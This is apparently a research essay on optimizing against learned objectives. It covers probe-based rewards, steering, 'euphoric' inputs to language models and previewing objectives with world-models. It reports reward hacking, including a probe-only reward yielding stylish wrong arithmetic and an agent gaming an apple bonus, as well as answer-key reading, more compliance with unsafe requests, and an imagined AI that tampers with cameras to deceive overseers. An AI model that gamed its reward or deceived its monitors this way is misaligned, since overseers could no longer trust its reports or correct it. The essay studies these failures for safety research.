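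Selecting responses with the probes also worked better than selecting them by Gemma's own written ratings. The best of 256 responses resolved 34 percent of the invented claims when chosen by the probes, compared with 22 percent when chosen by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training against Gemma's written ratings made it hallucinate more.

The last column is the clearest warning sign. In this test, the fall comes from taking the most common action rather than from the probes, and it is identical when Gemma's written ratings replace them. But reinforcement learning had the same effect without any vote, and by the end of training the model almost never maintained a true claim that the monitor had flagged.

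This result is easy to predict from the reward rules, which give credit for good corrections and retractions but never for maintaining a claim, even a true one. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, optimization drove the quantity the reward omitted to its minimum. The harm was small because the monitor wrongly flagged only about one true claim per answer.

The balance between fixes and retractions also depended on the rules. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted 50 percent of the correctly flagged claims and fixed only 3 percent. By step 96, retractions had fallen to 21 percent and fixes had risen to 10 percent. The model probably learned to retract first because that was the easier way to earn reward, and the rising λ then pushed it back. Without λ, it might have gone on retracting nearly everything.

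Between steps 300 and 360, the share of claims that the model either fixed or properly retracted fell in all three runs, from an average of 56 percent to 52 percent. Fixes were still increasing, so the decline may reflect a shift toward fixing claims, the harder task, more than overoptimization, but the experiment ended too soon to tell.

Stranger failures occurred in about 3 percent of answers with inserted responses, where an early mistaken response disrupted the rest of the answer. While discussing the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, for example, the model wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept returning to the case and retracting what it had written.

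All of these grades come from Gemini, which also supplied the labels for the probes. If the probes had learned a mistake that Gemini often makes, the language model could have exploited it and appeared to improve. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes gross errors unlikely but can't rule out subtle ones.

### What kept the reading honest

The frozen copy was probably the most important safeguard. When a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, training can raise the reading without increasing the property it is supposed to measure. With a frozen copy, the model can raise its score only by writing different text.

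The system in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also rewards internal signals and freezes the network that scores them, so that the scores keep the same meaning during training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares readings from the frozen original model with readings from the model being trained, on number puzzles where a model could cheat by peeking. Penalties based on either reading nearly eliminated peeking, but the rate of honest solutions was 0.71 with the frozen model and between 0.48 and 0.60 with the model being trained.

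After training, the probes in *Features as Rewards* worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. But the reward never depended on the trained model's activations, so training did not reward changes to them that would mislead the probes. The result therefore doesn't show that the probes would still work if the reward were computed from those activations.

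A frozen reader can also be wrong, and a strong optimizer can search for text that it misreads. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a run in a simulated control task where an agent exploited errors in a frozen reward model until the predicted reward was far above anything achievable, while its real performance collapsed. A much more capable model could also make claims about things that a frozen, earlier copy of it never learned, and no probe can recover knowledge that the copy's activations don't contain.

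Prasad and colleagues also argue that small probes help because their limited capacity lets them fit fewer wrong explanations of the labels than a full reward model. This makes accidental errors less likely, but it doesn't make a probe hard to fool. As with the image classifiers, even a weighted sum can have a large error if an optimizer controls enough of its inputs.

The extra terms in the reward rule out gibberish and vague answers, which limits the search to readable text. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, showed what can happen without such terms. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and arithmetic puzzles whose solutions a program could check exactly. Their probe ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 98 percent of the time, and using it to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy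 from 55 to 67 percent.

When the same probe became the only reward in reinforcement learning, the average score it gave rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57 to 32 percent. The probe had partly learned the style of correct solutions. In a second run, every solution eventually used features of that style, such as "Let me analyze this step by step", usually followed by wrong arithmetic. Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly replaced the reading network with the latest version of the trained model, so a frozen reading network might have done better.

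Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the exact check prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. The extra terms in *Features as Rewards* don't check the facts, so they can't do this. A false correction that is readable and specific passes them all, so its reward depends entirely on the probe.

The optimization pressure was also moderate. A KL penalty kept the model near a reference version of itself, but Prasad and colleagues replaced that reference with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed overall. They say their safeguards worked because learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe, and that further optimization could plausibly reverse this.

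Goodfire's wider plan to use interpretability in training has drawn stronger criticism. A commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argued that selection pressure moves into the parts of the network researchers don't understand, and so gradually destroys their ability to interpret it. Another commenter took no position on Goodfire but thought some designs could be safe. This commenter argued that people's compassion responds to what they believe about a distant friend, so the brain's reward system must respond to activations in a learned model of the world, yet compassion doesn't disappear with age. The example suggests that a link between reward and learned activations can last, but nobody yet knows which features of the brain make it last or how to copy them.

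### Forcing the feature itself upward

Researchers can also raise a concept's activation directly. In *steering*, they add to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, v is the direction that represents the concept, and α is the strength. Unlike training against a frozen reader, this raises the activation regardless of what the model writes. If someone did this to the household robot's concept of tidiness, the robot might treat a filthy kitchen as clean and stop tidying it.

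The best-known example is a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, researchers had found a feature that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they increased its activation. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

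These replies show some of what the model associates with the bridge, but not which state of the world would contain the most "Golden Gate Bridge", because the model wasn't comparing possible worlds. An agent that valued the bridge might guard it or build copies of it, and might have no reason to mention it.

Stronger steering doesn't bring us closer to that agent. Suppose a feature's activation ranges from 0 to 10 in ordinary text. Adding 2 mostly gives values that the later layers received in training, but adding 100 gives values they never received. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features and found that accuracy on a general knowledge test held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. Anthropic suggested that steering may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" from the model's perspective.

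Later papers also found that strong steering degrades a model's output. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), only 20 percent of 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at a steering strength of 3, and only 1.3 percent were at a strength of 5. Some of the output was just repeated markers. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), researchers steered a model toward seven types of question. Stronger steering matched the intended type better, but fluency and format got worse at high strengths.

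Steering can substantially reduce coherence at the strengths people use in practice. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers had an average coherence score of 49, compared with about 88 when researchers used prompting instead. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also found that a standard test of instruction-following missed the early loss of coherence.

Steering a model at high strength is therefore a poor way to find the states that best satisfy a concept, because it damages the model's ability to pursue them. A powerful optimizer aiming at the same concept would still be able to plan.

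Mild steering leaves the model working, but its effects can still be hard to predict. When Anthropic raised a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5, the share of anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6 percent. A feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9 percent over the same range. Someone choosing between the two features by the text that activates them would have expected the opposite.

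## Inputs built to maximize a language model's preferences

Researchers can search for an input that a model prefers to everything else, without steering or otherwise changing the network. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, tried this with language models. They fitted a score to each model's choices between pairs of options, then built texts and images meant to be chosen over other options.

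Ren and colleagues fitted this objective to the model's choices rather than reading it from inside the network. They optimized it strongly, and the resulting inputs were far from ordinary ones. The model itself was the judge, so they had no separate true value to compare with the score. Gao and colleagues had one because they used a gold model.

### From choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so they asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a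 program picked the ones likely to be most informative.

A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Because a model's choices vary from one attempt to the next, Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of an option x as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

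where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. A program adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the model's choices as well as possible.

If a goldfish has a mean utility of 0 and a parrot has a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model chooses the parrot 84 percent of the time. With the same variance, an option with a mean of 4 would lose to the goldfish about once in 32,000 tries, and one with a mean of 5 about once in 3.5 million. In a few hundred samples, both options would win every time against the goldfish. To measure the gap between them, researchers need to compare them with options of similar utility, which may not exist at the top of the scale.

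The fit also requires reasonably consistent choices. Across 23 language models, larger models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, such cycles made up less than 1 percent of the sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time, so the utilities only partly predict open-ended choices.

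### Could the utilities have come from activations?

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from a model's activations. In larger models, these probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly. Ren and colleagues did the same in twelve open-weight models. Their probes predicted 82.9 percent of choices, compared with 84.6 percent for the fitted utilities, according to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of this and similar work.

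A probe can therefore read a language model's preferences, at least for ordinary options. This doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects, and Williams points out that Ren and colleagues did not test this by steering along the probe's direction. He describes a later experiment in which Gilg and colleagues steered along a preference direction and made Gemma-3-27B choose tasks it would otherwise have turned down. The same method had no effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices essentially unchanged. The direction seems able to influence Gemma's choices without being the main thing that determines them.

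A hobby project described in the blog post *The Poison Is the Medicine* comes closer to optimizing a reading. It trained a small text generator to raise a weighted combination of internal readings in three different models at once, with weights derived from the Center for AI Safety's scores. The reward rose to 0.99, but that alone is weak evidence about how the texts affected the models, because the probe score in Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic experiment also reached 0.99 while the answers got worse.

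### Searching for the top

Ren and colleagues asked models about experiences as well as hypothetical events. They put two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They also compared images and audio clips, and tested 56 models in all. Then they searched for *euphorics*, which are inputs optimized to be as strongly preferred as possible.

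For text, the researchers used reinforcement learning to find a string that a model would rate as highly as possible in a hypothetical comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* website gives the full result for Qwen 2.5 72B. In it, someone stands barefoot on soft grass in the sunlight, with children laughing nearby and the smell of fresh bread in the air. They hold a loved one's hand in one hand and a cup of tea in the other. The text then becomes a list of words such as "safe, loved, happy, content" and ends with "enough". According to the website, models chose text optimized this way over saving a human life "in contrived settings".

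Images are easier to optimize than text because a program can change every pixel slightly, whereas it can only replace a word with a different word. Ren and colleagues optimized 256-by-256-pixel images by following the gradient, with forced choices as the only training signal. The most detailed figures come from *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an independent walk-through of the paper. It reports a search of 500 steps from random noise, although Gioino (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, describes thousands of adjustments to the pixels. For the vision model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near 4.5.

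The finished images look like pure noise to people, as did some of the pictures that AlexNet labelled with near certainty. The models' descriptions of the finished images mention kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a lush garden with deer and butterflies.

According to the walk-through, Ren and colleagues also had models rank 30 images alongside 644 text descriptions. The euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100 percent of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". Images optimized in the opposite direction, which the researchers call *dysphorics*, ranked below 99 percent of the texts, including one about an asteroid destroying the Earth. The Center for AI Safety advises against scaling up work on dysphorics, in case models can have experiences that matter morally.

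### What changed along with the choices

The inputs also changed several measures other than forced choices, which suggests that the search found more than a trick for winning those choices. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that the models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and that their open-ended writing became more positive. The share of positive experiences in a standard set of conversations rose from 79.3 to 96.3 percent.

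In another test, a model repeatedly chose among four options that looked alike. One always led to a euphoric image, one to a dysphoric image, and the other two to good and poor natural images. The model had to try each option once before choosing freely. Over 100 rounds, three vision models chose the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice. These figures also come from the walk-through.

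Ren told Gioino that the search optimized only the answer to "what do you prefer, A or B", and he took the changes in the other measures as a sign that wellbeing is a robust construct. The agreement is a real finding, but the measures were only loosely related on ordinary conversations. Williams notes that the average correlation there between a model's self-ratings and its pairwise choices was 0.47 across 42 models. This means one measure accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in the other, although the correlation was higher in more capable models.

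### Liked or misread?

These inputs may reveal what a model values most, or they may exploit errors in how it compares things. This question has to be answered separately for the images and the texts.

Suppose an image of noise makes a model represent kittens, babies and a sunny garden at once, more strongly than any photograph would. The model might choose the image, rate its own happiness highly, write cheerfully and keep returning to the same option, all because of one mistake about what the image shows. Agreement among these measures would show that they share a cause, but not that the cause is one of the model's values.

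The walk-through argues that euphorics don't simply confuse the models, because the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not fall meaningfully. This rules out general confusion, but it is weaker evidence against a specific error, since a model can misread a particular image and still do well on these tests.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that an image optimized for one model has little or no effect on another. Yet Mazeika and colleagues found that as language models get larger, their rankings of ordinary outcomes become more similar. If the images were preferred because they appealed to values the models share, we would expect at least some of that appeal to transfer. Each image more likely exploits the way one particular network processes pixels. The comparison is imperfect because the evidence for shared rankings comes from text and a different set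 of models.

The text is harder to dismiss because readers can see why it might appeal, but a realistic result can also exploit a scorer. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) describes a search for image edits that make vision-language models choose one option over another when shopping, hiring, looking for a house or booking a holiday. The edits, made by an image generator, changed the decisions of nine leading models. The paper presents its method as a way both to study the models' implicit values and to exploit their sensitivities. For example, if better lighting in a photograph makes a model choose a different house, the model may value bright rooms, or the photograph may have misled it about the house.

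The wording of the question also matters. Mazeika asked models which state of the world they would prefer, while Ren's question about conversations was which experience made the model happier. A person could truthfully say that an afternoon in the garden made them happier than reading a sentence about a cancer cure, and still give up the afternoon for the cure. So even if a euphoric image ranks high on Ren's question, the model wouldn't necessarily sacrifice a cure for it. The choice over saving a life is closer to a real trade, but it was hypothetical, and the researchers themselves called it contrived.

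Williams, who wrote his critique on a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, also argues that asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may lead it to play a character who can. He adds that the internal state behind its answer could be a preference or a belief about what is good, without anything resembling pleasure. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it remains unclear whether such systems express their own feelings or represent what a helpful assistant would feel.

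The euphoric text fits the role-playing explanation rather well. It describes bare feet, warm tea and a loved one's hand, which are pleasures for someone with a body. If a model learned from human writing what contentment sounds like, a search for the most contented text would probably produce something like this. Williams also reports that Gilg's preference direction depends on the *persona*, the character the model is portraying. The same model might therefore have one favourite text when playing a philosopher and another when playing an estate agent. Researchers could test this by repeating Ren's search for each persona.

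Williams does not accept the four-option test as evidence that models seek a pleasant internal state, because the options led to images and did not change the model's activations directly. He suggests that euphorics are more like *superstimuli* than drugs. Superstimuli are exaggerated versions of things animals naturally respond to. Some birds, for instance, will try to incubate an oversized artificial egg in preference to their own, a genuine response misdirected toward an artificial egg. The superstimulus comparison describes the images better than either of the two readings alone.

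He proposes a more direct test in which a model can press buttons that raise or lower the candidate activations directly, without showing the model anything. If the model learned to press the button that raised the activations, and pressed it more often when they started low, that would be better evidence that the state itself motivates the model.

### How much would a model give up?

Ren and colleagues offered models euphoric images as a reward while they dealt with unsafe requests. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the models complied more often, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases by less than 5. The images had little influence on this behaviour, even though they came first in a forced choice. A model that valued them more than ending world hunger should be willing to give up a great deal for them, but safety training may have outweighed the attraction.

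Ordinary treatment may matter more than optimized inputs. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers, an everyday input that nobody had optimized, made the model more likely to break rules. For example, it read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. The researchers call their results preliminary, and their number isn't directly comparable with Ren's because the models and behaviours differ.

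One test Jhaveri and colleagues propose for crediting a model with a welfare-like state is whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Euphoric images pass this test only weakly. The repeated choices in the four-option test are the stronger result, but they measure the same preference that the search optimized, with the consequences spread over many rounds.

An agent that chose its actions by these comparisons would still have a reason to fill its inputs with the images, whether or not their appeal depends on a mistake. As in the diamond example, the outcome would depend on whether its other knowledge could overrule the comparison. Researchers could test this by telling a model that an image is noise optimized to match its preferences, then offering the choice again. If the model still preferred the image to a cure for cancer, knowing how the image was made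 would not be enough to protect it.

### Would the ordinary rankings have predicted this?

The Center for AI Safety's website lists average scores for common kinds of conversation, which the walk-through attributes to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Here are some of them:

| Kind of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection, such as sharing good news | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
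| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| A user in crisis | −1.34 |
| An attempt to get around safety training | −1.63 |

The euphoric text expresses warmth and gratitude, as someone might have predicted from this list alone. They might also have predicted a conversation with a user, perhaps about a creative project that went well, but the text contains no user, no task for the model and no creative work, which ranks second in the table. The text also comes from a different model, which makes the comparison rougher.

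It would probably have been even harder to guess that the images would outrank large goods. A list that includes "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends" near the top suggests that an even better option would be a bigger achievement of the same sort. Mazeika and colleagues found a regularity that might have made people doubt this. When they varied the quantity N of something, such as the number of lives saved, a model's utility usually followed

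U(N) = a ln N + b

so that each tenfold increase added the same amount. Suppose b is 1 and a is 0.3. Saving one life then has a utility of 1, saving a thousand has about 3.1, and saving a million about 5.1. A picture with a utility of 4.5 would beat saving 100,000 lives. The curve shows how a very small thing could outrank a very large one, but it gives no hint that the small thing would be a picture of noise.

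Nobody could have predicted the images from the fitted utilities, even in principle, because the fit assigns numbers only to options on a list. A probe can score any input, so researchers could check whether one trained only on ordinary experiences also ranks the euphoric images highest. If it did, they could use it to search for inputs that maximize its reading. If it gave the images an ordinary score, then either the probe misses part of what drives the choices, or the images are chosen in some way that bypasses what the probe detects. We can't tell from the probe's accuracy of nearly 83 percent on ordinary comparisons which result to expect.

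The failure to transfer makes prediction harder still. Reward models with similar results on a public leaderboard could rank different answers highest, and vision-language models whose preferences matched on every item in a list could still differ on the top image. Researchers would have to repeat the search for each model, though this may not take long, since the search on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B surpassed the best natural image after about 75 of its 500 steps.

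## Showing people the states a learned objective favours before acting on it

Researchers mostly ran the searches for favourite words, images and texts on finished models, to find out what the models had learned. They can also search while they are still building a system, show people what they find, and correct the score before anything acts on it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a training method that does this, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

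The researchers' objective was a reward model trained on labels, so it wasn't read from inside an agent. But they searched for the behaviour the reward model favoured most and corrected the model before the agent acted. Engineers with a concept-level objective would want to do the same.

### Labelling imagined behaviour

ReQueST needs a world-model, here a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The world-model is trained on recordings of earlier behaviour and also estimates p(τ), the probability of a *trajectory* τ, which is a sequence of states and actions. The reward model rates each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe by averaging the ratings of four networks trained on the same labels from different random starting weights.

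To decide what to show the user, a program looks for the imagined trajectory

τ* = argmax [J(τ) + λ log p(τ)]

where J measures how useful a label would be and λ sets how realistic the trajectory must be, like the regularizers in image searches. The program runs one search for the highest predicted reward, where the reward model may be overrating something, and one for the lowest, which tends to find unsafe states. It also looks for a trajectory on which the four networks disagree, and for one unlike any that the user has already labelled. The user labels all of these, the networks retrain, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. Only then does the agent act, by planning with the world-model and the reward model.

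The clearest test used a square map with a goal toward the lower left and a trap toward the upper right. The agent started in the lower-left corner, and a few example routes showed it moving up and to the right until it reached the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these routes and assigned higher rewards to positions further in the same direction, so the first searches for high reward led to the upper-right corner. After the user labelled that corner neutral, the highest-scoring positions began to cluster inside the goal. This was a small example of extremal Goodhart, and the search exposed it before the agent acted on the learned reward.

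Reddy and colleagues then moved the agent's starting point to the upper-right corner, close to the trap. The agent trained with ReQueST never entered the trap. They also trained other reward models on the real behaviour of agents that started from the original point and either pursued the current reward model or acted at random. Those reward models didn't detect any unsafe states, and the agents that used them failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game and at classifying kinds of handwritten digits that were missing from the training environment.

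Several things made these tests easier than a real preview would be. The user was a program with access to the true reward. Reddy and colleagues wrote the map's world-model by hand, and their digit generator had already been trained on all ten digits. When they tested the digit and map systems without changing the conditions, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods. On the map, leaving out the reward-maximizing search did no harm, but leaving out the search for disagreement did. In the racing game, the search for low reward mattered most, because unsafe states rarely came up otherwise.

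### Contractors, apples and red blocks

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. Twenty of them spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena, and the world-model learned from their recordings. The agent's task was to eat two apples in the open and a third behind a gate. Contractors then spent ten hours rating 700 clips generated by the world-model, drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the other 200 had especially high or low predicted reward.

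In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning agent learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. With ReQueST, only the contractors fell during training, and they had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than the standard agent.

In another version, the distance between two red blocks carried the reward signal. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and hardly performed the task. The ReQueST agent did perform the task, because contractors had marked getting close to a block as bad.

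But the ReQueST agent also learned to exploit its objective. The contractors' curves peaked close to an apple, so an agent that maximized them would walk up to one and stand there. To make it eat, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back. The search for clips had maximized only the reward model's predictions, without the bonus, so nobody had asked the contractors about the behaviour that the complete objective favoured.

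Rahtz and colleagues wanted to watch the finished agent inside the world-model before deploying it, but the world-model wasn't accurate enough. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledged wouldn't be possible for a real task.

More recently, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ran ReQueST with real people on the racing game. Each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute, so a person had to wait about four hours for the 75 clips used for one of the best results. In the team's own method, a person plays inside the world model for about five minutes, sometimes driving badly on purpose. People then compare clips from these sessions and say which are unsafe. The clips were more varied than ReQueST's. With the same kind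 of labels, the resulting agent also scored somewhat higher, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.06).

Playing is less suited than search to previewing an objective, because a search can find states that players wouldn't think to look for. A few regions of the game appeared only in ReQueST's clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues thought these were probably rare situations that the agent didn't need to prioritize, which is reasonable for a racing car. But the state a powerful optimizer favours may well be a rare one. The researchers also suggest adding a few rounds of search at the end, which would recover some of what playing misses.

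### A preview of flourishing

For a concept-level objective, engineers could adapt ReQueST as follows.

1. Freeze the read-out, so that its scores can't shift during the search.
2. Search a generative world-model for states with high scores.
3. Repeat the search with more pressure and less weight on realism.
4. Turn the results into pictures, text or simulations that people can understand.
5. Have people judge them.

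Suppose engineers have a read-out F for human flourishing and a world-model that imagines a town fifty years from now. Let the rarity k mean that the world-model produces such a town about once in 10^k random draws. The search maximizes F − λk, which is ReQueST's formula with logarithms to base ten. These are the favoured towns, with invented numbers:

| What the reviewers see | Score F | Rarity k | Favoured when λ is |
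|---|---|---|---|
| Safe suburb: good schools and short commutes | 7 | 1 | above 1 |
| Short-week town: three days of work, busy choirs and workshops | 9 | 3 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Calm town: everyone is healthy, friendly and at ease | 12 | 7 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Laughing town: a happy family in every window | 15 | 13 | below 0.5 |

The reviewers like all four, and some like the laughing town best. But the calm town became calm by expelling everyone who was ill, sad or quarrelsome. Nobody lives in the laughing town, and its families are recordings on screens.

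What the engineers find also depends on how they search. If they drew 100,000 towns at random, they would see the short-week town about 100 times but would have only a 1 percent chance of seeing the calm town. A search that follows the gradient might reach the laughing town directly, or it might get stuck before getting there. Engineers should also look at the lowest-scoring towns, because a list of favourites wouldn't show a bias like the reward models' low scores for the names of some groups.

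Suppose the reviewers reject a town. In ReQueST, their labels would improve the objective itself, because the agent plans with the reward model they are correcting. If the read-out is only an estimate of an AI's existing internal target, retraining the read-out on the labels doesn't change the AI, which keeps pursuing the same target. The engineers would have to change the AI or decide not to use it. In Byrnes's plan, they could still choose another concept, as long as they ran the preview before the edit.

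### Errors in the world-model

Both strange towns are far from anything in the world-model's training data, so it may depict them inaccurately. In Rahtz's arena, apples flickered in and out of existence, and long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks weren't visible in the first frame, the world-model generated some in arbitrary places. Flaws such as flickering remained even when the team trained a world-model on 100,000 recordings.

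The search will favour such errors wherever they raise the score, for example if the world-model wrongly predicts that a town can feed itself without farms or trade. The weight on realism only partly protects against this, because the same world-model estimates what is realistic. The weight can also hide real dangers, because the world-model may treat a technology that nobody has invented as practically impossible when a superintelligence could invent it.

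Robotics researchers face a milder form of this problem when they train robots in imagined environments. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a method that keeps updating the world model with the robot's new behaviour, because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed robot visits. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that evaluating this kind of training still requires real interactions or recordings held back from training. Engineers could not check the laughing town this way without building it, because unlike the safe suburb it has no real counterpart.

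A rough world-model can still be useful. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the number of recorded games from 600 to 25, the world-model could barely reproduce a turn, yet the agent still drove surprisingly well. With 10 games, it could drive only in the most basic way. But unlike staying on a road, which depends on a few visible features, flourishing depends on a great many that a picture can't show.

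### Pictures that match what people would believe

The screens in the laughing town illustrate a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes with an imaginary security system. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and a search picks actions whose videos should get high ratings. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, although the AI must in some sense represent the tampering to predict the video correctly.

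Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it stays honest in harder ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts what the AI represents about the vault into terms that people use. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when something has fooled the person, and then only the direct translator gives the right answer.

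Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel one case in a thousand, the human simulator still matches every label, while the direct translator contradicts the mistaken ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, and rechecking or discarding the few labels that influence the reporter most. They doubt that extra cameras will be enough, because a sophisticated plan could deceive those too. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an undated LessWrong wiki entry, describes the problem as open.

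The same problem can affect a preview in two places. The program that draws the towns might show only what a visitor would see and leave out what the world-model represents behind the windows. The read-out may also have learned "looks like flourishing to people" if its labels came from people looking at pictures. Rahtz's reward model could not avoid this, because its only input was the predicted picture. A read-out that uses the world-model's internal activations at least has access to the hidden facts, but it could still learn to ignore them in training.

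Researchers could test for this by imagining towns with obvious deceptions, such as a painted backdrop with a visible edge, and asking the reporter about them. A wrong answer would reveal a problem with the reporter, but a right answer would show only that it can recognize deceptions that people can also recognize.

### Judging a strange world and its history

People may misjudge what they see even when the pictures are perfect. ReQueST requires a person to recognize an unsafe state, or at least a state close to one. Rahtz and colleagues thought this reasonable for current tasks, but warned that future AI systems might find harmful ways to tamper that people can't recognize. Reddy and colleagues gave public transport and long courses of drug treatment as examples of things users may already be unable to judge. Both groups suggest using AI systems to help people evaluate complex behaviour,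 which might work if those systems don't share the mistakes of the one under review.

Even a small share of wrong judgments can make this approach fail. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately changed some of the answers about clips in which the car did something unsafe. Their method worked fairly well with up to 10 percent of these answers wrong, but failed beyond 15 percent. Reviewers judging a society unlike any in history could easily be wrong more often than that.

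The engineers also have to decide how to handle pictures that nobody can interpret. Rahtz's contractors gave an unreadable clip a score of 0, halfway between the worst score and the best. That is harmless when the clip is unreadable because of poor graphics. But if people can't interpret the favoured future because it is too unlike anything they know, a middling score would rank it above every future that they understand and dislike.

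Showing only the finished town also hides how it came about, which is the problem with the calm town. ReQueST improves on a single picture by showing behaviour over time, but its racing clips were 50 steps long in a game of up to 1,000. A preview covering fifty years would have to leave out nearly everything, and whoever chose what to include would influence the reviewers' verdict. Reviewers could instead ask specific questions, such as how many people left the town and why, but they would need an honest reporter to answer them.

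A preview also leaves out whatever happens after it ends. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) varied the length of imagined episodes at random, partly to keep an agent from exploiting a fixed end point. An AI that knows reviewers will look at year fifty could use up the town's water and soil by year fifty-one. Varying the review date would make this harder, but reviewers would still miss a collapse that came after the latest date they saw.

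### Checks that don't need a full preview

One check that needs no pictures is to train several read-outs of the same concept independently and compare their scores. Reddy and colleagues measured disagreement between their four networks as the average KL divergence of each network's ratings from the group's average. If one of two networks gives a state a 90 percent chance of being good and the other gives it 10 percent, and both assign the remaining probability to unsafe, the disagreement is about 0.37. If both give it 99 percent, the disagreement is zero, even if both are wrong.

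Reddy and colleagues use the example of a runaway train that can kill people on one of two tracks to explain why cases where rules disagree are useful. A rule that minimizes deaths and a rule against actively causing harm agree when one track is empty or when the train is already heading toward the smaller group, so labels for these cases can't show which rule a person follows. The rules disagree when the train is heading toward the larger group, so that is the case to ask about. Similarly, engineers could search for towns that one flourishing read-out rates highly and another rates poorly, because each such town would reveal something the labels had left undecided.

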